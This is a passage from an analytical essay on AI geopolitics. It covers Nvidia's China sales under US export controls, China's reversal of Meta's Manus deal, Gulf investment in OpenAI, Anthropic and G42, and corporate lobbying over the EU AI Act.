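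Beijing also limits purchases of American chips, which weakens Huang's case for lifting the controls. Nvidia can't keep Chinese developers on an American platform if their government decides how many American chips they may buy. Huang could answer that Beijing learned from the controls not to depend on Nvidia. He may be partly right, since Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips freely before 2022. But lifting the controls now might not remove that distrust.

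Huawei's annual output and order book would be better evidence, because they would show whether it lacks buyers or capacity. If Huawei had unsold chips while Nvidia was selling the H20, and sold out once the United States stopped those sales in April 2025, Huang's account would look much stronger. The number of Huawei AI chips in data centres outside China would test his claim about the rest of the world. If that number stayed very small for several more years while the controls remained, he would probably have been wrong, or at least much too early. Huawei publishes little of this information, and intelligence agencies that may have it have reasons to keep it secret.

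### What Nvidia gained and lost

The company's accounts show its own gains and losses more clearly. *Segment Information*, a section of its annual report, gives revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and the August 2026 filing adds figures for the latest half-year.

| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
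| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $177.8 billion | 7% |

In the year to January 2022, before the export controls, China's share of Nvidia's revenue was about 26%, though Nvidia then counted by customers' billing address. For the quarter to July 2025, its revenue from China was $2.8 billion by billing address (Fortune, 2025) but $4.0 billion by customers' headquarters.

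Neither method counts chips that are physically in China. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia earned $7.9 billion from customers with headquarters there, of which licensed H200s brought in less than $0.9 billion. The rest must have come from weaker chips, gaming cards and other products, possibly including parts that Chinese server makers sell on to customers elsewhere. Ending the H200 sales therefore costs Nvidia much less than one might infer from the table.

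If China had kept its 19% share of Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2026 and Nvidia's other sales had been the same, Chinese customers would have spent about $47 billion, or $27 billion more than they did. Nvidia probably lost much less than that, because it couldn't make enough chips for everyone and could use much of the capacity freed from China to serve American buyers, who wanted newer and more expensive products. Its clearest losses were $4.5 billion on H20 chips and $0.4 billion on H200 chips that it had already made or ordered for China. Its net income in the year of the H20 charge was $120 billion.

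The US government took part of the profit on the licensed sales. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that sells for $100 costs it roughly $25. A 15% share would have cut its gross profit from $75 to $60, and a 25% tariff on the full price cuts it to $50. Nvidia told investors that it could not pass any of the tariff on to Chinese customers. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million, all from Nvidia's margin.

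Dealers may have done better. If the unofficial price of an H200 server a year earlier was close to what Nvidia's ordinary customers paid, the later price left about $600,000 per server for the intermediaries who got it into China. In that case, scarcity raised the price Chinese companies paid, and the increase went to those intermediaries.

Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, and the licensed Chinese sales made up about 2% of that. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. At least while American demand lasts, Nvidia can do without the market that Huang spent years lobbying for.

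Rivalry has cost Nvidia money in China, where it would sell its best chips if both governments let it. But fear of China may also have increased what American companies and governments spend on data centres, and therefore on Nvidia's chips. Nobody has measured this second effect, so it is unclear whether Nvidia would be better off if China became an American ally. The effect would outweigh the company's losses in China even if it accounted for only a modest part of Nvidia's American revenue, which was $149.6 billion in the year to January 2026.

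### Manus changes sides

A small company can try to move from one side of the rivalry to the other. Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. Its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan when it launched Manus in March 2025. The next month, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc chặn vụ Meta mua lại startup AI Manus*.

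Semafor reported in May 2025 that the US Treasury was asking Benchmark whether its investment in Manus fell under that January's restrictions on funding Chinese AI. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that it did not, partly because Manus used other companies' models and did not train its own.

That summer Manus became a Singaporean company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it claimed more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Meta acquired it on 29 December for more than $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, which solved most of the problem for Washington.

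In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began to examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) reports that on 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the companies to undo the deal. Meta maintained that it had complied fully with the law. But by June it had cut its operational and data links with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again and warned that some users would lose data they had created since the acquisition, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

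Neither the seller nor the buyer was legally Chinese by then, but both had reasons to obey. Manus's founders were Chinese, and they had developed much of the technology in China, where export law could still apply to it. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies advertise to foreigners on them, and this advertising brought Meta about $18 billion in 2024. A company with that much Chinese revenue would think carefully before defying Beijing over a $2 billion purchase, even if its lawyers doubted that the order was binding.

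Founders and investors had used the term "Singapore-washing" for moving a Chinese start-up's headquarters to Singapore to avoid interference from Washington and Beijing. The move helped Manus with American rules, which depend largely on where a company is based and who owns it. Chinese officials looked at where the people and the technology had come from, which the move could not change.

Some companies have left China more successfully. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video, started in Shenzhen, moved to Los Angeles and raised money from Benchmark in 2024, and Beijing did not publicly order it to reverse either step. It left earlier than Manus, before DeepSeek had made Chinese AI companies a matter of national pride, and it did not sell itself to a large American company. The order against Manus may keep some established start-ups in China, but it also gives Chinese founders who hope to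 sell to an American buyer a reason to start their companies abroad, before there is any technology in China for officials to protect.

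## Gulf money and data centres

Beijing reversed Manus's move from the Chinese side of the rivalry to the American one, but it had no comparable hold over G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 had announced in 2023 that it would cut its own ties with China. Its chairman and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. The UAE could offer American companies oil money, electricity and land for data centres. Saudi Arabia could offer much the same, and Qatar had the money. By 2026, state-backed investors from all three countries owned shares in leading American AI developers.

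### Microsoft and G42

G42 used Huawei as a supplier and owned stakes in Chinese companies. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, partly because it feared the chips would end up in China. A month later the New York Times reported on G42's Chinese ties. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) recounts that within weeks G42 announced it was dropping its Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides."

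In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" on security and export rules. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which consulted the US and Emirati governments about it. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke the terms. Washington was therefore relying on Microsoft to enforce the agreement against its own customer, though US officials could still refuse licences for more chips.

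Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" in June 2024 because it pushed Huawei out. According to a Bloomberg report that Lim cites, G42 was selling its Chinese stakes in exchange for assured access to American technology such as Nvidia's chips. G42 said it wanted to work with the most advanced AI companies, which were American. Both explanations can be true, because G42 couldn't get the best American technology without American permission.

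Washington had most of the leverage because it decided whether G42 could buy chips, and G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers months before Microsoft announced its investment. But the ties to Huawei also helped G42, since the White House would otherwise have cared less about who invested in it. Microsoft had little control over what either government wanted, but with official support it gained a large customer and got rid of a competitor. It had worked with G42 before and would probably have sold it cloud services even without the rivalry with China, but it wouldn't have had the White House's help against Huawei.

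Some members of Congress doubted that G42 had changed sides. In July 2024 two Republican committee chairmen asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the deal went any further.

### OpenAI and Stargate UAE

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the diffusion rule, which would have capped chip imports by the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Two days later, Trump and the Emirati president attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The two governments reserved the computing capacity for big American cloud companies and other approved providers.

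The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, the pilot of OpenAI for Countries. G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts its cost at $30 billion. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, gave a similar figure in January 2026 for the whole 5-gigawatt campus. That sum is very unlikely to cover five gigawatts, because Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost of a single gigawatt, including chips, at $50 billion or more.

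Chip licences came more slowly than the announcements suggested. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Washington reportedly issued the first licences under the agreement in October, for American companies only, after the UAE had made firm plans to invest in the United States. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts. This is about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts and little more than 1% of the planned campus, so G42 will have to keep applying for licences.

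The Straits Times reports that, in return for the chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. In May 2025 the White House described the investment promise as a commitment to build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If the UAE keeps this promise, it will help to pay for at least one gigawatt of capacity in the United States for every gigawatt it gets at home.

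OpenAI has published security terms for such projects. Nobody can access its models or systems without its direct approval, and it protects the models with encryption and hardware safeguards. It also reviews the risks of each new model before deploying it, because some may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". The review would let OpenAI keep its most dangerous models out of Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI makes the judgement itself, and customers there will want the newest models.

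In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, a host country gains power over a foreign company once the company has built there. This applies only weakly in Abu Dhabi, because a company controlled by an Emirati official is building the data centres. The UAE could still raise electricity prices or demand computing time, but a quarrel might leave it with expensive buildings and no new chips to put in them. US leverage may therefore grow as construction proceeds, at least until another country can supply chips that are nearly as good.

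By September 2026 the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were still due to come online that year. A war had started in February between Iran on one side and the United States and Israel on the other. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces published a map that they said showed the Stargate site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Six people told Reuters that officials were revising the plan and would probably spread the later data centres across the country, put some underground and add air defences, while the first phase went ahead with extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

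The remaining four gigawatts would have been difficult to power even without the war. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The war also gives American companies a reason to ask for better terms or build elsewhere. But Washington has another reason to defend the UAE if data centres full of American technology sit next to an American base. The UAE may have partly wanted this, since Al Olama described the campus as a way to build alliances.

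OpenAI was still expanding in Abu Dhabi that autumn. OpenAI's Rod Solaimani mentions four new agreements there on government, energy, investment and technology in *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), an article by WAM, the Emirati state news agency. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) adds that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20–30 billion. Solaimani also said that OpenAI's talks with Emirati officials began in 2023 with the question of where to find enough chips and energy. If he remembers correctly, OpenAI was interested in the UAE's resources well before it offered governments "democratic AI".

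### Would the Gulf have built on Chinese technology?

OpenAI argues that unless enough AI infrastructure gets built, other countries may run their AI on Chinese technology instead of American. This argument has a real basis in the Gulf, because Huawei was already there. Schwartz quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks, who called the Emirati investment "hugely beneficial for the United States" when China hawks objected. Supporters can also point out that nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, in the region the campus would serve. If those people get used to American services, Chinese companies will find it harder to win them over later.

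The argument is weaker for chips than for anything else China sells. The US government thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts each, they would have filled less than a third of Stargate UAE, and Chinese customers wanted them too. China could have sold telecoms equipment and cloud services to the UAE, but could not have supplied a 5-gigawatt AI campus.

China is a real alternative for software, and American chips do little to keep Chinese models out. Al Olama's government presents K2 Think, a model from a university in Abu Dhabi, as proof of what the country can do. The developers built its first version, released in September 2025, on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. G42's chief technology officer, Kiril Evtimov, told the audience Schwartz reported on that countries could use open-source models for some purposes where other options cost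 too much. Many of the best open-source models are Chinese. A government can keep its promise to use American hardware and still run Chinese AI on it, unless its agreement with Washington also covers models.

Critics of the deals worry that chips, or their use, will reach China through the Gulf. Sacks has replied that the chips come in server racks weighing about two tons, so an inspector can count them. Nvidia made a similar point in 2025, when Anthropic was defending strict export rules. A spokesperson quoted by Combs (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding*, mocked "tall tales" of chips smuggled in fake baby bumps or with live lobsters. Counting racks would reveal theft, but a Chinese company could rent the chips through a local firm without moving them. In May 2025 the two governments promised checks on customers' identity, which are supposed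 to prevent this. The checks depend partly on G42, whose Chinese ties caused the worry.

### Anthropic's change of mind

In early 2024 the administrators of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, were selling the exchange's roughly 8% stake in Anthropic. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national-security grounds. A firm from Abu Dhabi bought the largest part of the stake for about $500 million. Either Anthropic did not object to a buyer from the UAE or it could not stop the sale. The money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic had still not taken any from the Gulf.

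In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic employees on Slack that the company was now open to Gulf investment. The message soon leaked, and *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes much of it. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* (The Decoder) reports that he meant the UAE and Qatar and accepted that their investments would "enrich dictators". He wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business.

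To limit the danger, he wanted investments to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", with no power over the company. He doubted this would be enough. A fund that might invest in the next round has "soft power", he wrote, and the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to more than a purely financial stake. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by getting closer to the Middle East. The industry had not taken a common position, so Anthropic would put itself at a disadvantage by refusing the money.

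The message is better evidence of Amodei's motives than a press release, although he was trying to persuade employees who might object. It describes a prisoner's dilemma similar to the one OpenAI's countries plan was supposed to create, except that the companies are the prisoners and Gulf investors benefit. The rivalry that pushed him towards Gulf money was mainly with other AI companies. He would have felt that pressure even if China had no AI industry, unless he thought only China made it urgent to stay at the frontier.

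Anthropic's first big Gulf investor arrived less than two months later.

| Financing | Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Gulf investors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar Investment Authority |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX |
| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX |

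Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) notes that Anthropic called the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, a "significant" investor. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) reports that the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and programming. G42 and the state fund Mubadala set up MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's fund and Humain own shares in xAI too.

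The Gulf's share of the $108 billion raised in these three rounds isn't public. But American firms such as Sequoia Capital led the largest round, according to Darasha in *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Anthropic probably needed Gulf money more in July 2025, when Amodei still expected it to be hard to do without. By November 2026 the company could also raise money on the stock market. Gulf investors therefore had some leverage over Anthropic at first and much less later, unlike OpenAI's partners in Abu Dhabi, who provide a site and government customers as well as capital.

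Amodei was right that the investments would enrich the region's rulers. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading, leaving MGX with an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). Some of this gain may belong to outside investors from whom MGX has raised money. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* mentions investors from Asia, Europe and North America as well as the Middle East.

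It is harder to tell whether the soft power Amodei feared has had any effect. He still opposed chip sales to China in September 2026, but that position does not hurt his Gulf investors. A better test would be whether Anthropic still opposes large chip exports to the Gulf. In 2025 it defended the diffusion rule, which would have limited those exports.

### What investors and hosts may not do

A large stake in Anthropic brings little control. MGX's gain equals the value of about 206 million shares at $97.17 each, and its whole stake must be worth more than that. MGX may therefore own about as much of the company as Dario Amodei, who holds about 245 million shares according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust chooses most of the board. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing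 Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* also describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held largely by strategic partners. MGX also bought shares in the public offering, which carry one vote each, so it has at least some votes.

American investment screening encourages the same arrangement. The Committee on Foreign Investment can review even a small foreign stake in a company with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to technical secrets or a say in important decisions. A stake with none of these rights usually falls outside its powers. "Purely financial" investment therefore saves a Gulf fund from a long review and protects Anthropic's independence. The rules don't cover the soft power Amodei described, because an investor can hint that it might skip the next funding round without using any formal right.

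The main restriction on data centres is the chip licence, which can specify who may own the chips and who may use them. Model weights, the files that contain a trained model's abilities, have had less protection. The diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but Washington dropped the whole rule. Since then, decisions about sending weights to Abu Dhabi have depended mostly on companies' own policies, such as OpenAI's pre-deployment reviews, and on their agreements with officials. A company can keep the weights in the United States and serve Emirati users from there, but it then has less need for the Abu Dhabi site.

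Neither kind of restriction addresses the objection that AI companies increasingly depend on unelected governments. The UAE bans political parties, and Sheikh Tahnoun is at once its security chief, the chairman of the company building OpenAI's data centre and the chairman of a large investor in OpenAI. If he wanted a favour from OpenAI, these roles would give him leverage even if he never mentioned a vote or a contract. American ministers also put pressure on companies, as they did on Anthropic in 2026, but courts and elections limit them more.

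### Who set whom against whom?

One reading of these deals is that small rich states have played the superpowers and their companies against each other. Saudi Arabia fits this reading best. According to the Financial Times, a venture fund of its state oil company, Aramco, invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024, the year Anthropic turned down Saudi money. Saudi Arabia then got the same allowance of American chips as the UAE. But its resources are limited. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain, which wants to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centres, was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion for them from local and foreign investors.

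A simple bargaining model shows how good a deal the UAE got when it had to choose between American and Chinese technology. Suppose American technology is worth 100 to the UAE and Chinese technology 60. The UAE would then make concessions worth up to 40 to get American technology. Suppose also that the United States would lose security worth 30 if the UAE built its systems on Huawei technology. Washington would then give up to 30 to prevent that. Any deal between these limits leaves both countries better off, and a state skilled at bargaining with superpowers should end up receiving close to 30.

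In practice the UAE made most of the concessions. It gave up Chinese partners, promised to finance American data centres and accepted limits on who could use its own campus. In return it was allowed to buy chips at the seller's price. As with Nvidia's sales to China, Washington controlled the supply, so it could collect concessions instead of paying to prevent a sale. Without the rivalry between the United States and China there would have been no export controls on the Gulf, and the UAE could have bought from both countries.

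The rivalry did bring MGX one clear gain. In January 2026, as Combs mentions, MGX took a stake in the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States. American law had forced TikTok's Chinese owner to give up control of the US business, so the stake would not have been for sale without the rivalry. An investor from a third country that both governments tolerate can profit from deals that neither side's companies could make alone.

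The UAE may also have had influence in Washington that a two-state model leaves out. Two weeks before the campus was unveiled, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, said that MGX would use the company's digital dollar to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and nobody has shown that the investment affected the chip deal. If it did, the UAE had more leverage than the published terms suggest.

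MGX has less reason to set companies against each other than Amodei's complaint implies. It owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that it also has a data-centre venture in France with the developer Mistral. It profits whichever company wins, and a price war between them would cost it money. Still, companies competing for its next investment may offer it more than it asks for, which is roughly what Amodei feared.

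Washington will be able to demand less from the Gulf if Chinese chips improve. In the example, if the value of Chinese technology rises from 60 to 90, Washington can demand at most 10 instead of 40. For that to happen in practice, Huawei would have to make enough chips for export as well as for China, and the UAE would have to be willing to abandon American-equipped data centres that had cost it tens of billions of dollars.

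## Lobbying over the European Union's AI Act

The UAE made substantial concessions to get American technology, whereas the European Union already relied on it and worried mostly about that dependence. Companies lobbying over the EU's AI Act appealed to European governments' fear of falling behind American and Chinese industry, and later used the US government's willingness to threaten an ally with tariffs.

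### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act has been in force since August 2024. Most of it concerns uses of AI, especially "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into their products. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of these models to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers need not supply the documentation unless their model carries "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents,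 and protect the models from hackers.

The rules for general-purpose models changed a lot on the way to the final law:

| Text | Duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No separate duties |
| Council (member states), December 2022 | Some high-risk duties if customers could use the system in high-risk ways, with details to follow |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Risk assessment, data checks and registration for all "foundation models", with extra duties for generative ones |
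| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | A code of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| Final law, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for nearly all; testing and risk reduction only for systemic risk; fines |

### Altman's threat to leave

OpenAI had been lobbying in Brussels for almost a year before its chief executive mentioned leaving the EU. According to a Commission record that TIME obtained through freedom of information requests, three OpenAI employees said at a meeting in June 2022 that they worried officials would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In a seven-page white paper sent to officials that September, the company opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and asked for exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions.

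On 24 May 2023 OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told reporters in London, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that he objected mainly to the draft act's high-risk label. According to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, Altman also told Reuters he had heard the draft would be "pulled back". Some members of the European Parliament denied this, and Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the law, said they would not let American companies blackmail them. Altman withdrew his threat to leave Europe two days after making it.

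OpenAI's threat to leave the European market was hard to believe. The Decoder's *AI overregulation* (2023) remarked that OpenAI had never planned to leave that market to Google. The fines in the final law also make leaving look unattractive. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of $40 billion, a quarter of them in Europe. Leaving would cost it $10 billion in sales a year, whereas the largest fine for breaking the model rules, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $1.2 billion. Leaving makes sense only if the company is fined repeatedly, compliance is very expensive, or the regulator can order the model off the market anyway.

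Parliament's text of 14 June did not label general-purpose systems high-risk. It did require developers of generative models to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Union AI amendments approved* (2023) explains. Parliament's committees had already approved much the same rules on 11 May, nearly two weeks before Altman spoke, so his threat can't have led to them.

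The white paper may have had more effect. Lawmakers dropped the amendment it opposed and added an exemption for AI that only assists a human decision. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group that wanted stricter rules, told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". OpenAI answered that policymakers had asked for its views. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same thing with far larger staffs, so the documents are much better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of whose arguments persuaded lawmakers.

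### European champions

Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, had 22 employees when it began lobbying over the Act's rules for foundation models. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, ran the company's relations with the EU from a new office in Brussels. He helped to start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". As a minister in 2022, he had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if its rules then differed from America's.

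The fullest account of this campaign comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying and has an interest in finding it effective. The group reports that O's shares in Mistral had earned him €23 million. It also counts twelve meetings that Aleph Alpha, a developer based in Heidelberg, held with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, between June and November 2023. Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers argued for regulating applications of AI but not the models themselves, and the German government adopted that position. The founder of Dust, another French start-up, boasted after a dinner with President Macron that the state had announced something based on his advice within a week.

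On 9 November, at a technical meeting on the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly left two hours early. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies. On 18 November the three governments circulated a paper asking for a code of conduct instead of legal rules, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Euractiv (2023), which saw the paper, reported that it proposed starting without penalties.

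The lobbying achieved about half of its aims. After 36 hours of talks in December, the negotiators dropped most of the requirements Parliament had wanted for all foundation models, including checks on fundamental rights. But the remaining rules were binding, and the strictest applied to the most powerful models. Corporate Europe Observatory thought only OpenAI's GPT-4 was powerful enough to face these at the time. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis praised the improvements "on the finish line".

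Mistral's gain from the threshold didn't last. By outside estimates, training Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, twice the threshold. The lighter rules for smaller models still help European start-ups, but they help small American and Chinese developers just as much.

Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would offer Mistral's models on its cloud service. Green members of the European Parliament asked whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed big American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

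Mistral's lobbying could have helped Microsoft without any secret arrangement between them. Mistral wanted light rules for its own models, and Microsoft had less need to lobby once a French company was making the same case to the French president. Microsoft's investment in Mistral was also small next to the roughly €385 million that Mistral had raised in December 2023 from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz, and a start-up that needs customers has good reason to sell through a big cloud company. Emails between the two companies from the autumn of 2023 would show whether they had an arrangement, but none have been made public.

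The partnership weakens Mistral's earlier argument more. If sparing foundation models was meant to make Europe independent of American technology, ministers should have asked whose computers European companies would use to run their models. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build large general models in 2024. Mistral did better, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025, so the hope for a European champion had some basis.

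In this case the rivals were mainly American companies, and their home state was Europe's chief ally. A government may pay for an alternative to foreign suppliers because it fears high prices or losing access during a trade dispute, even if it doesn't fear attack. Mistral and Aleph Alpha invoked these fears much as American developers invoke China, but with far less money.

### Meta's refusals

Meta used access to its models as leverage. In July 2024 it said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. That September, the licence for Llama 3.2 let companies and individuals based in the EU use the text models but not the ones that process images. The April 2025 licence for Llama 4 barred them from using any of its models.

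The AI Act was only part of this dispute. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked the company to pause its plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The text of European data protection law had not changed by May 2025, when the regulator let the training go ahead after Meta offered clearer notices and an easier way to object. Meta got the data it wanted, though it had lost some European users for its models. But regulators across Europe had spent that year working out how the law applied to AI training, and they would have had to do so even if Meta had released all its models there.

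Independent experts wrote the code of practice in consultation with companies, campaign groups and researchers, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the Act.

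Lobbying had probably already changed the code by then. Early drafts required signatories to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The March 2025 draft made this optional, and the final list of compulsory risks covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Companies had complained that the drafts were too demanding, but some of the experts may have thought that discrimination didn't belong among dangers specific to the most powerful models. Meta had said months before publication that it would not sign the code as it stood, and the final version did not change its position.

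Meta gained little legally by refusing to sign the code. Companies that don't follow it still have to obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta may have wanted to preserve its objections for court, or to show its own government that European rules were unreasonable.

### Appeals to Washington

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would work with Trump to push back against governments that were "going after American companies". In an interview that month he complained about Europe's fines and compared them to tariffs. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, best known for its warnings about China, OpenAI also asked the government to keep "less innovative countries" from imposing their laws on American AI firms. OpenAI made this request while discussing copyright and didn't name the EU, but the EU's copyright rules for model developers were the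 obvious example.

Pressure through tariffs works differently from jurisdiction shopping, in which a company threatens to leave. A company that left would lose its own sales, whereas a tariff puts the cost on European carmakers and steelworkers. With tariffs, the company also doesn't have to persuade anyone that it would leave.

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code of practice, but the Commission published it three months later. In August the two sides issued a joint statement on trade and promised to deal with "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the EU did not agree to change the AI Act. Within days Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital rules he disliked. In November Howard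 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told European ministers that lower steel tariffs depended on changes to the EU's digital rules.

In December 2025 the US trade representative's office named Mistral among the European companies that might face retaliatory fees or restrictions. Mistral had become well known enough as Europe's AI champion that the US could threaten it to put pressure on the EU.

It is uncertain how much of this pressure came from the companies. Most of it concerned EU laws on online content and digital markets and member states' taxes on digital services, which cost American companies more than the AI Act did. Trump had fought over digital taxes in his first term and needed little encouragement. American officials also had their own objection to European rules on online speech. Still, when Zuckerberg asked Trump for help, Trump had already shown that he would use tariffs for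 a wide range of purposes.

### The 2026 delay

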